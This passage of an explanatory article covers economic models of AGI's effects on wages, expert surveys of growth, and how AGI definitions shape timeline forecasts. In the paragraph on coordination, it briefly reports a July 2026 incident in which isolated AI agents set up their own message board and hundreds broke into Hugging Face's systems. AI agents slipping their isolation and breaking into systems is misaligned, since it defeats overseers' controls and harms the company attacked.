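| ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Above every human's | Above 1 and every human's | One giant AI firm takes the large market, and all coordinators lose their jobs |

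Specialists keep their jobs in all four cases, but for the fourth, Imas and colleagues consider only AI that has just crossed the threshold.

With minimal AGI, specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. Human teams are still better than the AI, but firms can run as many copies of it as they like. The extra supply lowers the product's price to the cost of making it with AI, and human firms have to sell at that price.

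This is consistent with Restrepo's result that total wages don't fall, because the two measure pay differently. If the human firms produce as much as before, the new wages imply that the price of their product has dropped by just under a third. Specialists could therefore buy about as much of it as before. They would be worse off to the extent that they spend money on things AI hasn't made cheaper, such as housing.

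Job losses can be gradual or sudden. When Imas and colleagues gave workers a better alternative to these jobs and then slowly raised AI's task skills, a mixed firm of people and AI gradually shed its specialists. When they raised AI's coordination instead, all twelve specialists kept their jobs until coordination reached about 0.85. AI-only firms then became cheaper than human ones, and specialist employment fell from twelve to zero at once, a drop that could not have been predicted from the steady employment figures before it.

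Nobody has measured c for a real AI system. Imas and colleagues believe today's AI coordinates badly, and cite research in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They also cite an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up their own message board and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They count this as a coordination failure because the agents weren't doing their assigned work. But getting 700 agents to join one attack takes a lot of coordination, so the incident could equally suggest that AI is closer to coordinating well than it seems.

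Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and say that their scenarios aren't forecasts. Still, their model points to an ability missing from most definitions of powerful AI. Amodei's definition requires that copies can work together, but not that a thousand copies do so better than ten.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it.

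Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030, regardless of whether anyone uses it. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can.
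- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%. In software, at least, progress already seems faster than the slow scenario describes. In February 2026, the month the survey closed, Claude Opus 4.6 had, by METR's estimate, a 50% chance of completing a twelve-hour task, though METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs.

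The table gives median forecasts for the United States around 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in early 2025.

| Group | Yearly growth, all things considered | Yearly growth, rapid scenario | Participation, all things considered | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
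| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

In the economists' rapid scenario, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. Karger and colleagues attribute the loss of about 10 million jobs in that scenario to AI. That is roughly half of the fall in labour force participation, and they attribute much of the rest to an ageing population. The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario, and their typical range for growth around 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

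So far, the data show weaker hiring of young people in some occupations but no general loss of jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records through June 2026. It finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic trends would predict. Neither result proves that AI is responsible. The gap for young workers shrinks once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for education, and higher interest rates and the end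 of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the missing white-collar jobs. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment.

### Why growth might stay modest

Economists in the survey most often gave slow and uneven adoption as the reason for their modest forecasts. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some pointed to sectors where human labour would remain a bottleneck, an idea economists have worked out in much more detail.

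Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such bottlenecks "weak links". They assume that every task is essential, so even if some tasks are done in unlimited quantities, the others still limit output. For example, if output is the harmonic mean of ten equally important tasks, the formula Imas and colleagues use for skills, then AI that did five of them in unlimited quantities would only double output. AI that did nine would raise output tenfold, and only AI that did all ten would remove the limit. The gains are larger if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, but most of the gains still come from automating the last few tasks. AI that covers 99% of tasks could therefore be worth far more than AI that covers 90%.

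Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to US data since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These numbers are preliminary and rest partly on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year.

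The economist Daron Acemoglu expects even less. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, he estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success. The paper itself suggests that the last weak link is the human time needed to check AI's work.

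Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its harms. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when every link matters, breaking one can be very costly. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might do little for growth but could still help someone hack the financial system.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times faster, as the industrial revolution did, mainly because an economy can build more AI workers. At present, doubling machines without doubling people brings diminishing returns. If machines are also the workforce, the economy can double both, and the larger workforce also produces more new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks,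 and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident in it.

Believers in explosive growth mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than they allow for. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues produces runaway growth even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI research.

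Automation might also lead to more automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a larger economy generates more data and builds more machines, which together let firms automate more tasks and enlarge the economy further. Data or machines alone produce only finite growth, but both together produce runaway growth. Limits on land, energy and raw materials would presumably stop it at some point.

In Restrepo's model, output grows with computing power once the last bottlenecks are gone. If computing power grew at 29% a year, as it did from 1980 to 2007, output would double about every two years and nine months. Until the bottlenecks are gone, by Jones and Tonetti's reasoning, growth could stay close to normal for decades.

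But weak links alone don't seem to justify the survey's 3.5% annual growth for the rapid scenario. At that rate, the economy would be about 2.3 times its current size by 2050. In the ten-task example, unlimited AI in nine tasks allows a tenfold increase, or about 10% a year over the same period. To get 3.5%, economists must also be assuming that firms adopt AI slowly, that AI labour remains far from unlimited, or that people keep doing many more tasks than "surpasses people at most tasks" suggests. The first two are reasonable for 2030 but harder to defend for 2050.

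### Countries with little computing power

These changes matter most to countries that own few computers. Suppose two countries each have a workforce equivalent to 100 units of computing power in Restrepo's model. The first also owns 900 units of computing power and the second owns none, so the first is ten times as rich as the second. If the first country's computing power doubles twice, it becomes 37 times as rich as the second. The second country is no poorer than before, but it gains nothing from the growth.

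The poorer country could still benefit from better technology and cheaper goods, but the danger is greater for a country that depends on selling office services abroad. If minimal AGI cut the price of those services by almost a third, as in the coders' and writers' example, the country could afford much less imported food and fuel even if it kept every job. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that AI could make the ways poorer countries grew quickly in the last century less effective.

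A country with many data centres but no leading AI firm might still send a large part of the income from AI abroad, because developers charge for their models. Restrepo's model leaves this out because it assumes that everyone knows how to build AGI, so all the profit goes to whoever owns the hardware. A giant AI firm of the kind Imas and colleagues describe would make the problem worse. Their model assumes that firms only break even, so customers everywhere get the savings. But a real firm with no serious rivals could keep its prices up, and its profits would go to its shareholders and the government that taxes it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats such a radical concentration of the world economy as an unlikely but serious risk.

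CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox* warns that many countries may also come to rely on foreign AGI for health care, research and even national security, which would give the suppliers the kind of political leverage that oil exporters had in the twentieth century.

Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income out of the gains or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Both are much easier for a government with data centres on its own territory. A country without them would have to buy a stake in data centres abroad, preferably while wages still make up most of its income.

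## How much do forecasts depend on the definition?

A government that wants to invest in foreign data centres while its people still earn good wages needs to know when AI will be able to do their work. Forecasts range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but part of that range exists only because they answered different questions.

### 2047 or 2116?

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran for the research group AI Impacts, the median forecasts for two milestones were 69 years apart. Both milestones require unaided machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. The median date was 2047 when the question was about every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and 2116 when it was about every occupation ("full automation of labour").

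This gap is hard to justify, since machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. If anything, they should be able to do every occupation first, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation.

One possible defence is that a job is more than a list of tasks. A researcher who works on such surveys says that people can reasonably disagree about this, in the discussion under the November 2025 forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. But connecting tasks is also work that people do, so "every task" ought to include it. Even if it doesn't, 69 years is a very long time for machines to beat people at every task and still be unable to combine them.

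The gap is therefore mostly a framing effect, in which people judge the same prospect differently depending on how a question describes it. A journalist could have reported either date as the year when researchers expect machines to replace human workers. Both forecasts are now outdated because the researchers answered before AI agents could do much useful work. The survey is therefore poor evidence about timing, though it is still good evidence about how wording affects forecasts.

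### Current forecasts and their criteria

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the criterion for AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The baseline is human performance in 2025, and running the AI can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

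This definition is far more precise than most. But in a footnote to the same article, the criterion is beating "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of tasks, which is a much higher standard of skill.

The experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date for AGI is 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057, judging by the panel's conditional figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

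The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. Its "Automated Coder" milestone is met when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. A much harder milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), requires an AI to match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

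The group's forecasts moved a lot in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They also expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development much. They make April's dates for Automated Coder look too late, because that milestone is easier than replacing researchers.

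Inconsistent labels make the forecasts harder to compare. The AI Futures Project's own charts label TED-AI "AGI", while Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls the same milestone superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other things people can mean by "timelines", such as the time until AI affects the physical world or until people can no longer change the outcome.

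Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two AGI questions. The weaker one requires "a single unified software system" to pass a set of tests that includes a Turing test, school mathematics and an old Atari game (Metaculus, 2023). The median date is September 2027, according to figures Metaculus published in the second half of 2026. Current models could probably do most of what the question requires, so some of the remaining uncertainty may be about whether anyone will run the tests.

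The stronger question has a median forecast of November 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers that question's definition too strict because one of the four conditions is general robotic ability, and robots lag behind other AI. An AI could do any remote job and still not meet the definition because it lacked that ability.

Both Metaculus forecasts have changed since 2020. In 2023, according to The Decoder, forecasters expected weak AGI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had in early 2020. That date has passed, and the forecast is now 20 months later. The median for the stronger question was 50 years away in 2020. It stood at 2033 in February 2026 and moved more than two years closer within months.

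Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the company never said how likely this was. "We expect" suggests a chance above 50%, but its leaders also said "could". The definition also shifted slightly. Amodei's essay requires AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while the submission requires only "matching or exceeding" one.

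| Criterion | Who forecasts | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at up to five times the cost | Experts | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Automated Coder: company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030, now probably too late |
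| Superhuman AI Researcher: AI alone preferable to the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| TED-AI: matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Weaker AGI question: one system passes a set of tests | Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | Median September 2027; middle half of the forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 |
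| Stronger AGI question: harder tests, including robotics | Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | Median November 2030; middle half runs from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Powerful AI: beats the best people in most fields and at all remote work | Amodei | June 2026 | Likely after another year or two of progress; previously late 2026 or early 2027 |

### How much of the gap comes from the definition?

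Comparing forecasts from the same group of people shows roughly how much the definition matters. On Metaculus, the median date for the stronger AGI question is a little over three years later than for the weaker one. Users also expect superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI, or about January 2030, which is ten months before the median date for the stronger question. Fewer people answered the superintelligence question, and medians don't add up exactly. But if superintelligence might arrive before the stronger definition is met, that definition is probably testing something other than intelligence.

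The panel's experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, two decades before their conditional date for AGI. They also think AI could have enormous effects without meeting the AGI criterion. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, while their AGI forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80%). The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. Still, it fits Karnofsky's point that AI might transform the world before it can do most jobs.

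Definitions explain much less of the difference between the panel and the AI Futures Project. TED-AI requires more skill than the panel's AGI, yet its forecast date is decades earlier. Some of the gap could exist because the panel answered six months before METR's findings and the AI Futures forecasts leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. But most of it must be real disagreement about AI progress. Tadepalli identifies one of the main points in dispute: whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon match experts at everything else. It might not if progress in other fields depends on data that is slow to collect. METR's findings concern only AI research, so they can't settle this.

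How much a definition matters also depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve. If a capability grows exponentially, the delay from a stricter threshold is:

Extra time = doubling time × log2(stricter threshold / looser threshold)

An AI's 80% time horizon has typically been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore delays the forecast date by 2 to 2.6 doublings. That is eight to ten months if horizons double every four months, or about 14 to 18 months if they double every seven.

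In April, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year, while Lifland's estimate was 125 years. They differed partly on how much reliability the job required and partly on how to count the hours when many people work on a task in parallel. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calculated that replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months with his own 4.5 months moved the model's date from June to October 2028. Also replacing the required horizon moved it to December 2029. What the milestone requires therefore accounted for 14 of the 18 months' difference, and the current pace of progress accounted for four.

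With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, a 125-fold difference in the requirement would add about 31 months. In the model it added only 14 months, presumably because the doubling time can shorten.

By August the AI Futures Project preferred to measure how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, which left less room for this kind of disagreement. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speedup was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponded to a speedup of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive around May 2028. Raising the required speedup to 32 would delay it by less than four months.

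The record of past forecasts gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most were too low, with superforecasters among the furthest off, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The panel's own short-term forecasts fit the general pattern of underestimating progress. Its experts predicted that the best 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. But forecasters who underestimate next year's progress on software tasks won't necessarily underestimate progress across all office jobs by 2050.

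### When a vote share looks like a probability

A precise criterion doesn't help if people misread the answers. In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much like those in the economists' survey described earlier. They then predicted what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

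The share of panelists expected to call progress "rapid" is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and that 30% of panelists will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 30% chance that every panelist will call it rapid and a 70% chance that none will. Both should answer 30%, but only the second thinks most panelists might choose "rapid". *A major flaw* compares this to an election forecast, in which a candidate likely to get 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, but certainly not a 55% chance.

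The institute corrected its report by early December 2025. In the new version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the format because asking people to predict the panel's later judgement makes it possible to reward accurate answers. That is an advantage when nobody can measure the outcome directly, though the result is a forecast of opinion.

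The post also objects that the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate could still choose it, because they only had to pick the closest match. But calling that much progress "slow" might lead people to expect more. The report's author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Software has since moved faster than that scenario describes, so the objection now seems stronger for robots than for programming. Without a second version of the question that includes stagnation, nobody can tell how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers.

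The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Very small probabilities are unusually hard to estimate, so forecasts of AGI dates are probably far less sensitive to the answer format.

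### Writing a question that someone can resolve

Some forecasts have no criterion. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them come true. That is a good rule, but he can't use it to grade "AGI 2027", which states no conditions.

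Other milestones have definitions that nobody can check. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company has to choose between its human engineers and its AI, so watching what companies do can't settle whether Automated Coder has arrived. Another reader complained that "virtually all" cognitive tasks could mean almost anything. A reply, apparently from one of the forecasters, accepted the weaknesses of Automated Coder but said that the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. One suggestion was to compare a company's spending on AI with its payroll, which is measurable, although a change in the price of AI could trigger the milestone.

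Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in late 2025 to make Anthropic's prediction testable. It took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could automate virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work within a given company, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be clearly false. The article put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because existing trends pointed to a later date. One of those trends implied an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured a horizon that long in May, so 6% now looks too low. The test also gives no result if AI can do nearly all AI research but not most office jobs.

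A question that avoids most of these problems might look like this:

*Before January 1, 2030, will an AI system that any US business can buy pass the following test?*

- **Tasks:** The organisers draw 400 pieces of work at random from everything people in the US were paid to do entirely on a computer in 2025, weighted by pay. They keep the tasks secret until the test.
- **Success rate:** The AI gets one attempt at each task, and at least 80% of its results have to be acceptable as finished work.
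- **Cost:** The AI's fees, plus the cost of any human help, come to no more than the work cost in 2025, adjusted for inflation.
- **Permitted help:** The AI can use any software and ask the client questions, but nobody corrects its work or tells it how to do the task.
- **Judge:** Three experienced buyers of that kind of work decide by majority, without knowing whether a person or an AI did it. An organisation with no financial interest in the result runs the test.
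- **Adoption:** It makes no difference whether any employer uses the AI.
- **If nobody runs the test:** The question is void, and doesn't count as a "no".

The first difficulty would be drawing the sample. The organisers would have to estimate how much pay each kind of work accounts for, and the test's results could depend on those estimates. They would also have to decide what counts as one piece of work. If they include projects that take months, judges may need weeks to check each result, but if they divide those projects into short tasks, the test no longer measures whether AI can finish long projects.

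An AI can also meet an overall pass mark of 80% while failing at whole occupations. It could be useless at video production and still pass because video accounts for a small share of pay. LEAP avoids this by setting a standard for every occupation, but then one unusual occupation can determine whether an AI passes.

Luck can also affect whether an AI passes. An AI that would succeed on 78% of all such work has almost a one in five chance of scoring at least 80% on a random sample of 400 tasks. If five companies each tested an equally good AI on a separate sample, the chance that at least one would pass is over 60%. The question should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a second test to confirm a pass.

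The test covers only AI that businesses can buy. If a laboratory had a system that would pass easily but kept it for its own research, the correct answer would still be "no".
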